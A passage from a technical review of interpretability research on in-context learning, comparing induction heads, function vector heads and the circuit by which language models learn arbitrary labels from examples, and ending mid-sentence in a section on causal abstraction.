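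For those models they relied on indirect arguments. More than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning appears while the induction heads are forming, which gives a naive estimate of the heads' share. Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism stays the same. Some heads that copy random tokens also appear to perform much more abstract kinds of in-context learning. Such examples show that a head can do more than copy, but not how much worse the model would be without it. Olsson and colleagues graded the best evidence for each claim themselves:

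| Induction heads account for | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| most in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The last cell of the table is the hypothesis itself. Later researchers tested it with ablations in larger models, and by then they had a rival mechanism to compare it with.

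### Vectors that carry a task

In 2023 two groups independently found activations that seem to describe the task in a prompt. Todd and co-workers called them function vectors, and Hendel and co-workers called them task vectors. They resemble the task vector that Gibson and colleagues' task recognition head computes for Markov chains, but they come from full-size language models. Yin and Steinhardt extract them by Todd and co-workers' method. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, it works like this:

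1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →" and average each head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot → short, tall → cold, big →", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer, "small".

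The rise is the head's function vector score. In symbols, for a head $a$, a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and the right answer $y$,

$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big),$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on task $t$. If the probability of "small" rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the score on that prompt is 0.07. The average covers many different pairs of opposites, so it can't hold the answer to any one of them. It can hold what the prompts have in common, which is the task.

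The function vector for a task is the sum of these averages over the highest-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads and added their vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed shuffled prompts. In every model they tested except Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the model's accuracy on intact prompts. The vector is therefore nearly sufficient to make the model perform the task, given a prompt that still shows the format and the kind of answer expected.

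### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also gave each head an induction score, its prefix-matching score on a sequence of 50 random tokens that repeats once. They took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2.

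Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and shared 5 to 15 per cent of their heads in the rest. Function vector heads also tend to lie in slightly deeper layers. But the two scores are related. A typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head has a similarly high function vector score.

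To see which group matters more, Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation to remove the 1 to 20 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores or the highest function vector scores. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads in all 12 models, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

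A head that ranks high on both scores would count in both experiments, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the comparison without the overlap. When removing induction heads, they kept the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, whereas removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads, and that earlier ablation studies credited induction heads with the effects of heads that do both jobs.

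The comparison isn't quite even because Yin and Steinhardt selected function vector heads for their effect on the answers to few-shot prompts, but induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. Testing on new tasks doesn't remove that difference. In a task such as naming a country's capital, the right answer also appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens has nothing to copy. The result is good evidence that literal copying doesn't produce few-shot ability in these models. It is weaker evidence about the looser kind of induction in Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis, because a score based on repeated random tokens may miss heads that match by similarity.

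### One kind of head turning into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight snapshots of training in each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

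Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why induction scores fall in some function vector heads during training. The first is that induction helps a head learn something more useful, and the head then abandons induction. This doesn't account for the function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. The second is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads over more uses. In that case, function vector heads with no sign of induction should matter less, but removing them hurt the model's performance a lot. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

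Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did. Function vector heads therefore can't have supported the early gains, and induction heads are the obvious candidates. Induction heads may thus matter less in a finished model than they do during training.

### Why the measure changes the answer

When Yin and Steinhardt used the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, induction heads came out ahead in all but the smallest models.

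Part of the reason is that the measure subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another. Suppose removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.10 at both the 50th and 500th tokens. The difference doesn't change, so the heads seem irrelevant. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.02 at the 50th token and 0.08 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.06 and these heads look important, even though removing them did less damage at both positions.

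Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in real models. They removed 9 per cent of the heads from three language models of about 3 billion parameters and measured the loss at every position up to the 4,096th. The damage from removing function vector heads appeared early in the text and then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the model with the ordinary design, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more in all three models.

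The token-loss difference therefore identifies heads that help more with late tokens than with early ones, which needn't be the heads that help most with late tokens. It can also get worse while a model improves. It fell during training in all of Kapl and colleagues' models because they improved more at predicting early tokens than later ones.

### Models that rely more on induction heads

The other two models in that comparison reuse layers. A depth-grown model starts with few layers, and the researchers duplicate a block of them at intervals until the model reaches its full depth. The copies then train separately. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once, with the same weights each time. Kapl and colleagues grew one model from 4 layers to 36. Their looped model also applied 36 layers, but only 28 were distinct because it used a block of eight twice. Both models and the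 ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

The researchers repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again excluding the overlap. When they ablated a large share of the heads, removing induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks in all three models.

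Duplication helps explain why the grown model has such strong induction heads. Kapl and colleagues traced its 12 strongest back through the duplications to only four heads in the original 4-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from the two of those four that were already good at induction before the first duplication. So an induction head that forms while the model is shallow can spread to many layers.

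Each language model had only one training run, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between runs. A smaller experiment, with several runs of each design, supports the idea that reuse favours learning from context. The models classified handwritten characters, and could either remember each character's label or read it from the examples. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to read labels from the context than an ordinary 12-layer model did, but were worse at remembering them. However, an ordinary 4-layer model behaved much like the grown one, which had started with 4 layers, so some of the effect may come from starting shallow.

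### Strong induction heads that the model doesn't need

A high induction score shows only how a head attends. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether strengthening induction heads would make a model better at few-shot learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and added short copying exercises to some models' training data. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 in the same or reverse order. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation.

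In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier. They made little difference to few-shot scores. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text did best on function-style tasks like those Todd and co-workers studied. At every size, the model trained only on natural text also predicted ordinary text better than the others, perhaps because the exercises displaced some natural text. Reversed exercises produced hardly any heads that copy backwards.

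Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in every layer. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the function-style tasks, with the change from removing the same number of random heads in brackets.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
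| With forward copying | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed copying | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

The models trained only on natural text lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models depend on a few heads for induction, while the exercises create heads that can substitute for one another.

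The evidence for that conclusion is noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17 per cent. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of random removal changes the ranking, with an accuracy loss of 10.4 points for natural text, 14.1 with forward copying and 12.5 with both kinds. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had both the strongest induction heads and the greatest dependence on them. The best-supported result is that stronger induction heads in the smaller models didn't bring better few-shot learning.

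These ablations seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, because removing induction heads from a 1-billion-parameter model reduced its few-shot accuracy by a fifth. But Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function vector heads, so some of the heads they removed may have been both kinds. One head per layer is also about 4 per cent of all heads in that model.

### Heads that copy meanings

If induction can work by resemblance, some heads should copy the meaning of a word and not its exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Many words consist of several tokens, as "windowpane" does if it is split into "window", "p" and "ane". A token-level induction head about to copy this word should attend to "window". A head that copies the whole word should attend to "ane", because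 earlier research suggests that models collect the meaning of a word at its last token.

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues used a prompt made of random tokens, a name, and then the same random tokens again. They took each head's output at the end of this prompt, where the name would come next, and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt contained different tokens. They then measured whether this raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that raises it has apparently carried information about the whole name, since an ordinary induction head supplies only the next token. To find token-level heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. Selecting both kinds of head by their effects makes the comparison more even than selecting one kind by attention scores and the other by effects.

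The two rankings had few heads in common. In Llama 2, the token-level heads attended mostly to the next token and the concept-level heads mostly to the end of the next word, although some heads attended a little to both.

Feucht and colleagues next gave the models ten words and asked for a list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Removing the concept-level heads from Llama 2 damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Removing the token-level heads destroyed the copying of random tokens and did little harm to the other tasks. Llama 2 could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do it. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token-level heads were less clear in Pythia.

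After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-level heads, Llama 2 kept the meaning of a sentence it was asked to copy but changed the wording and the order of the phrases. Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

In another experiment, they took the outputs of 80 concept-level heads from a prompt that asked for a Spanish word to be translated into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a Japanese word to be translated into Chinese. Llama 2 then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese. When they swapped the outputs of function vector heads instead, the output language changed but the word's meaning did not. This shows that concept-level heads supply the meaning of the word, while function vector heads supply the task to perform on it. The two sets of heads overlap, however, since the top concept-level head was also the top function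 vector head in both Llama models.

These results support part of Olsson and colleagues' idea. Language models have heads that copy in a looser sense than matching tokens, and translation depends on them. But most of these are not the heads that copy random tokens, so a study that uses random tokens to find induction heads will tend to miss them.

### Heads that copy an operation

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied whether language models can infer an arithmetic step from examples and apply it to a new sum. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asks for 3+3. A model that has picked up the pattern should answer 7. Six recent language models could all do this to some extent, and they improved with more examples.

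Ye and colleagues traced the circuit in Gemma-2 9B by activation patching along individual connections, using ordinary sums as the comparison prompt. They found three groups of heads, which they think work as follows:

- *Previous-token heads* act at each answer in the examples. By the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already drafted the answer 2. When a 3 turns up instead, these heads attend back to the "=" and record the discrepancy at the 3.
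- *Function induction heads* act at the last "=". They attend to the answers in the examples, collect what the first group recorded and write "add one" into the residual stream.
- *Consolidation heads*, in the last two layers, seem to combine this with the ordinary sum to produce the answer.

The first two groups are arranged like an induction circuit, except that function induction heads retrieve the change that the examples made to the expected answer, rather than the token that came next.

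With 16 examples, Gemma answered 86 per cent of the off-by-one sums as intended. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

They also inserted each head's output into a prompt with no addition in it, such as "2=2, 3=". For an input $x$, one head raised the score of $x+1$, another raised the scores of all digits above $x$, and others lowered the score of $x$ or $x-1$. Together, nine heads produced something close to "add one".

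The same six heads take part in other tasks that involve a shift. Replacing their outputs reduced accuracy on addition where the answers are off by two, on multiple-choice questions where the answer moves one letter along, on a cipher that shifts letters and on addition in base 8. The model wasn't good at base 8, though. For example, 13+35 is 50 in base 8 and 48 in base 10, so the model has to correct both digits of its base-10 answer. It did so in only 16 of 100 such problems. It seems to have learned a simple shift from the examples, but not the rule for when to apply it.

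In Llama 2, function induction heads don't overlap with the function vector heads that Todd and co-workers found. The function vector heads lie before layer 20, and the function induction heads lie in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues think function induction heads are a special case of function vector heads that comes into play when the late layers have to adjust an answer that earlier layers worked out.

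Their circuit is incomplete and doesn't reproduce all of the model's behaviour on the task. They found it using prompts with four examples, on which Gemma was right only a third of the time. They also studied the effects of patching the heads but didn't analyse the heads' QK and OV circuits, so it is still unclear how the heads turn a recorded discrepancy into an instruction to add one.

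## How does a language model learn arbitrary labels from a prompt?

Suppose a prompt lists short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, which is "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The prompt ends with a new complaint and an arrow, and a language model of moderate size will usually continue with "bar". Training can't have taught it this pairing, so the answer has to come from the examples. An ordinary induction head can't choose between the labels, because the current token is the arrow, and both labels have followed it equally often.

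Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed that the model labels a new sentence in three steps. It builds a representation of each sentence, attention heads merge that representation into the label that follows, and later heads copy the labels whose sentences resemble the new one. To test this in Llama 3 8B, they cut attention connections on prompts with four examples. Cutting the connection from the labels to the token just before the answer lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, while cutting the same number of random connections had almost no effect. Leaving out the examples lowered it by 18 points, so some of their benefit must reach the answer by other routes.

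Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the steps in much more detail. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are base models (trained only to continue text) with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The paper is a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it.

Gao and Gao measured success by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. Their main tool was activation patching between two prompts that are identical token for token except in one place. For each group of heads they chose, they also tested a random group of the same size from the same layers. They confirmed the chosen groups on newly drawn prompts.

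### What a label token stores

In this account, the residual stream at each label token works like an entry in a key-value memory. Later attention heads match against the key, which is the class of the sentence before the label (here, complaint or compliment), and copy the value, which is the label itself.

Gao and Gao used patching to separate the role of the keys from that of the values. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which moved Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole change. As they point out, this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Patching only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86 per cent of the change. In the eight heads with the sharpest attention, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16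 nats, while patching the keys moved it by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction.

The second experiment kept the labels and replaced one sentence, so that "foo" followed a complaint. With six examples in the prompt, this changed Qwen's margin by −2.87 nats. This time the keys of the same eight heads accounted for −0.55 nats and their values for +0.10. Patching all the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35. Gao and Gao attribute this larger effect to the keys alone in their text, but their table of effects lists keys and values together, so the result for the eight heads is cleaner evidence. As a control, they substituted a different sentence of the same class and length, which changed the margin by only 0.08.

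The effect was much smaller in the other models (−0.23 nats in Llama and −0.33 in SmolLM3). In Llama, patching showed that nearly all of the effect came from layers 7 to 20.

### Writing the class into the label

About twenty heads in Qwen's layers 10 to 23 attend from a label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the label's residual stream. One direction is enough to encode two classes. No single head accounts for more than 5 per cent of the effect, and the top twenty together account for 64 to 92 per cent. However, removing six heads that Gao and Gao had singled out had no more effect than removing six random heads. The evidence that the label's residual stream stores the class is therefore stronger than the evidence about which heads write it.

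The models never learned some distinctions, such as word parity, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao added the class direction for parity to both the label tokens and the new item, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Adding it in only one of the two places had little effect. The models also didn't represent the distinctions they failed to learn in a linearly readable form at the arrow. Gao and Gao infer that examples can only attach labels to distinctions a model already represents, though they describe this link as correlational.

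### Finding the matching labels

At the final arrow, the model needs the class of the new sentence. Gao and Gao replaced that sentence with one of the other class, which moved Qwen's margin by −1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23, accounted for −0.53 nats of this shift, while no random pair accounted for as much as 0.05. The output of these two heads is nearly orthogonal to the direction that stores the class in the labels (cosine similarity 0.07). Later heads can still match the two because their QK circuits compare one direction with the other. SmolLM3 and Llama had no such pair and spread this step over many heads.

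About ninety heads in Qwen's upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then attend from the arrow to the labels whose stored class matches and copy those labels. They behave like induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, whereas removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. When Gao and Gao patched in the outputs of these twenty readers from a prompt with the classes reversed, the margin shifted by 1.08 of the 1.80 nats that separated the two prompts.

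Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many readers because no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats takes at least seven. To test this, they doubled the output of three readers, which raised the margin by 0.40 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. But removing the other seventeen lowered it by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three only reduced that loss to 0.46. The seventeen must supply something that the three can't, and the limit on each head's output doesn't explain what.

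### How attention divides among the examples

Because of the softmax, the labels compete for each reader's attention. Let a non-matching label have weight 1 and a matching one weight $e^L$. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match, the share of attention on the matching ones is

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}},$$

where $r$ is the total weight of the other text and $e^S$ is the weight of the first position in the prompt. Readers use that position as a sink for attention that they don't spend on labels, much as induction heads use a start token when they find no match.

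The formula restates the softmax, so the empirical claim is that each head's constants stay the same from prompt to prompt. For example, consider a hypothetical head with $e^L = 9$ and $r + e^S = 12$, and a prompt with twelve examples. With two classes, six examples match, and the head puts 54/72, or 0.75, of its attention on the matching labels. With six classes, two match, and the share falls to 18/40, or 0.45. In the experiment, the most selective heads put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on the matching labels with two classes and about 0.45 with six.

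With constants fitted to twelve-example prompts, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share of attention on the matching labels for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a lenient test for the weaker heads, since some put only a few hundredths of their attention there. On prompts with one example per class, the same constants gave median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

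The formula's predictions failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had set a target of a median error below 0.07 but found 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the predictions were almost always too high. For example, one head put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. If nearly all the rest of its attention went to the sink and the other text, the formula would predict almost 0.25 for nine. Each head's attention to the sink stays about constant as examples are added, but its total attention to the matching labels levels off, so about the same amount is divided among more labels. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why.

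### A signal that some label has repeated

With one example per class, Qwen gave the right label only about 20 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 60–80 per cent with two examples and 96 per cent with six. Qwen could also learn a label that occurred only once if other labels in the prompt repeated, so it seems to respond to a property of the whole prompt.

Gao and Gao looked for the signal by comparing prompts in which two labels each occurred twice with copies in which all four labels were different. At the final arrow, the two kinds of prompt differed along one direction in the residual stream, which Gao and Gao call the gate. Prompts with repeats had values of about +18 along it, and the others had values of about −21. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Mean-ablating these heads lowered the value for prompts with repeats from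 18.3 to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The drop accounts for about half of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and Gao and Gao don't know what causes the rest.

The gate works mainly by making readers attend less to the sink. When no label repeats, one of the strongest readers puts 0.91 of its attention on the first position and copies no label. Adding the gate direction to such a prompt, at the strength the model uses, lowered the sink's score relative to the matching label by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three readers. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

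How the gate affects the answer is less certain. With the sixteen repeat-detecting heads disabled, adding the gate direction raised the margin on prompts without repeats by 0.58 nats. When Gao and Gao removed that direction only from the queries of the twenty readers, the gain fell to 0.43 nats. Removing a random direction instead left it at 0.58. The readers' queries therefore carry about a quarter of the effect, or a third when the added signal is twice as strong. Gao and Gao could not identify how the rest reaches the answer.

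The gate also varies between models. On prompts without repeats, Qwen gave a label 10 per cent of the time and Llama 67 per cent. Disabling the repeat detectors moved the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but Gao and Gao consider the effect on the answer established only in Qwen.

### Suppressing the most recent label

Another 24 heads in Qwen, in layers 22 to 34, lower the logit of whichever label came last. Gao and Gao call them brakes. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

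The brakes, the heads that hold back the right answer, help offset a bias in the readers, whose attention scores are 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last label than for the first. Cho and colleagues found that models represent sentences more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, which may explain this kind of bias. Without the brakes, Qwen prefers whichever label came last, but its average margin still rises, so the average is a poor guide to whether the brakes help on a given prompt. Even with the brakes, reordering the examples changed the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts.

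Tests of single heads can miss such a group. In Llama, no single head in the upper layers changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

### Are the named heads enough?

Gao and Gao also kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. The result depended on the replacement. When they used averages from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. When they used outputs from comparable prompts with the same pair of labels, 79 heads preserved about 60 per cent of Qwen's margin.

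They later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words, bringing the total to 189 of Qwen's 1,152. On prompts with symbol-like labels, these heads alone gave a margin of about 1.4 nats, compared with 0.55 for the full model and about −0.1 for a random set. The 189 heads are therefore enough to choose the right label, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour closely, because the omitted heads mostly lower the margin. The test also left every position before the final arrow untouched, so it doesn't show how the labels acquire their stored classes.

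### Labels that already mean something

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models examples labelled with various nonsense words. The models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 per cent on a meaningful answer such as "dog". When every example had the same label, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less across six models and four tasks. Both results fit a circuit that copies whatever appears in the label positions.

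The meaning of a label can still compete with the examples. Gao and Gao used real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food, and then swapped them. Qwen3-4B favored the label that fit the examples by a margin of 5.40 nats before the swap and 0.35 nats after it. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, measures how far the model follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures how far it follows the words' meanings. Gao and Gao repeated this in four sizes of Qwen3.

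| Parameters | Margin, exchanged labels | Follows the examples | Follows the meanings | Restraint on meaning from brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.03 |

Wei and co-workers reported in 2023 that only large models follow swapped labels. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a gate in models of every size they tested, and concluded that the balance between them changes with scale. They emphasised the brakes on word meaning, whose combined effect rises with the margin on swapped labels. But the readers' combined effect also rises with each increase in model size, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

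In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel describes a similar pattern as the number of examples grows. A three-stage circuit for applying abstract rules to arbitrary tokens was already working before the models became accurate. Each head's causal contribution grew up to eightfold between one example and ten.

### Building the circuit by hand and by training

Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer attention-only transformer by hand. The first layer writes classes into the labels and detects repeats, the second pools the repeat signal at the arrow, and the third reads the matching labels. The model reproduces the softmax formula exactly, by construction. On prompts with repeats, its margin was 0.83 nats. Disabling the repeat detector sent 0.54 of the readers' attention to the sink and cut the margin to 0.39, and adding the gate signal back restored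 it to 0.84.

To see whether training would produce the same parts, Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. The trained model had label tokens that stored a class and one or two readers in the last layer, but no gate. The repeat direction was at chance on new prompts in all six runs. Gao and Gao say this makes sense in hindsight, because the answer always followed from the examples in this data, even when no label repeated.

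They then changed the data so that the correct answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The margin was about 9 nats when a label repeated and about 2 when none did. Pushing the activations along the gate direction clearly shifted the margin both ways in one run, only one way in two runs, and neither way in the fourth.

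This is good evidence that such training produces a gate. It is much weaker evidence about why language models have one, because any network that fits the altered data has to treat the two kinds of prompt differently. For the explanation to apply to language models, ordinary text would need a similar pattern, in which labels signal a dependable rule only when they repeat.

Gao and Gao report some evidence from snapshots of the OLMo-2 language models that, in real pretraining, copying repeated labels develops first, then holding back when no label repeats, then matching by class. No single model showed the full sequence. The 1-billion-parameter model never reached the last stage, and the 7-billion-parameter model had already reached the first two by its earliest snapshot.

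### Failed predictions and limits

Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed besides the softmax formula. They expected that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, because the bias towards recent labels hurts performance on such prompts. After 400 steps the brakes were unchanged, but removing the readers did about three times as much damage as before. They also expected the brakes' combined effect to grow steadily with model size, but it fell from 3.8 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.3 at 8 billion. They predicted that removing the seven heads in the last layers that contribute most to the answer would reduce performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with an interval that includes zero.

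This account covers choosing between two labels for short sentences, with up to twelve examples and mostly single-token labels. It doesn't cover instructions, long tasks or prompts that bind many classes at once. Other few-shot tasks may need additional mechanisms. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B on several tasks and found that gathering information from the examples was largely enough for some of them. In others, the representation of each example also took in information from earlier examples, especially the one just before it, so treating the labels as independent entries would be too simple for those tasks.

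### Three circuits in succession

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) follows a two-layer transformer throughout its training on a related problem. The data had 64 classes of item, 32 labels and three tasks, each pairing items with labels differently. A prompt contained four pairs from one task and then a new item. The new item's label generally couldn't be copied from the examples, so the model had to infer the task from them. Accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each one.

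| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | What the prediction uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item attends to itself | The new item attends to itself | The new item only |
| About 75% | The new item attends to the labels | The new item attends to itself | The new item and the labels |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | The new item attends to the labels | Whole pairs |

The labels in the prompt can help even when the model ignores which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain why with a simpler version that has two tasks, where no two items share a label within a task. Suppose the new item's label is "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If "blue" appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be "red". With $K$ items and four examples, the wrong label appears with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess.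 The expected accuracy is 79 per cent for 8 items and 56 per cent for 32, and trained models matched these predictions closely.

Networks restricted from the start to one phase's attention patterns levelled off at that phase's accuracy, and the network given the final patterns reached 100 per cent almost immediately. With several heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly because different heads formed different circuits in parallel, although their attention patterns still changed abruptly.

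The last of the three circuits resembles Gao and Gao's. In both, one head joins each item to its label and a later head reads the labels. But Minegishi and colleagues' model stores three complete tasks in its weights and uses the prompt to choose between them, whereas the meaning of an arbitrary label like "foo" has to come from the prompt.

The middle circuit keeps working when the labels in a prompt are shuffled. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels often do little harm to language models, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a similar circuit explains why. This can't account for how a model learns "foo" and "bar", because both labels appear in every prompt, and a model that ignored which examples they were paired with would have no basis for choosing between them.

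To check for the same pattern in a language model, Minegishi and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts with two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from each label to its review was strongest in the early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was stronger in the middle and later layers. Gao and Gao's writers and readers appear in the same order, but Minegishi and colleagues averaged attention over all the heads in each layer and didn't intervene on any head.

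## What does it take for weights to implement an algorithm?

Gao and Gao's account of label learning reads like a short program that stores each sentence's class at its label, finds the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copies them. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what it takes for a system to implement a program, because the same question arises for brains.

### When any pairing counts

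An early answer was that a physical system implements a computation if someone can pair its states with the computation's states so that the steps match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this is far too easy to satisfy. For example, if a stone warms in the sun from 15 to 18 degrees, we can pair 15 degrees with "reading the last 7", 16 with "finding the earlier 7", 17 with "moving one place on" and 18 with "answering 4". Under this pairing, the stone goes through the steps of induction on 7 4 9 7 in order. We could also pair the same temperatures with four steps of a tax calculation. If any pairing counts, almost anything implements almost any computation, and we learn nothing about a transformer by saying that it implements induction.

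The pairing fits only what happened to the stone on one occasion. If the input had been 7 5 9 7, the computation would have ended with 5, but the stone would have warmed up in the same way.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces these arguments to the assumptions that a computation is a chain of undivided states and that there are almost no limits on how those states can be paired with physical ones. In David Chalmers's 1996 reply, the state of a computation is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the computation's rules require. To do induction, the stone would need one part for the current token and others for what came before each earlier token, and a change in one of those would have to change the answer.

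### Interventions that agree

Chalmers's reply depends on what it means for causal relations to match. Geiger and colleagues make this precise with causal abstraction, which describes both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for example by fixing its variable at a chosen value.

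Their first example is a task psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The task is to decide whether two pairs of items show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both don't. An obvious algorithm takes four inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1, and computes three variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3 = A_4$, and the answer $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$.

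The system is a small network with inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$. Its first hidden layer computes

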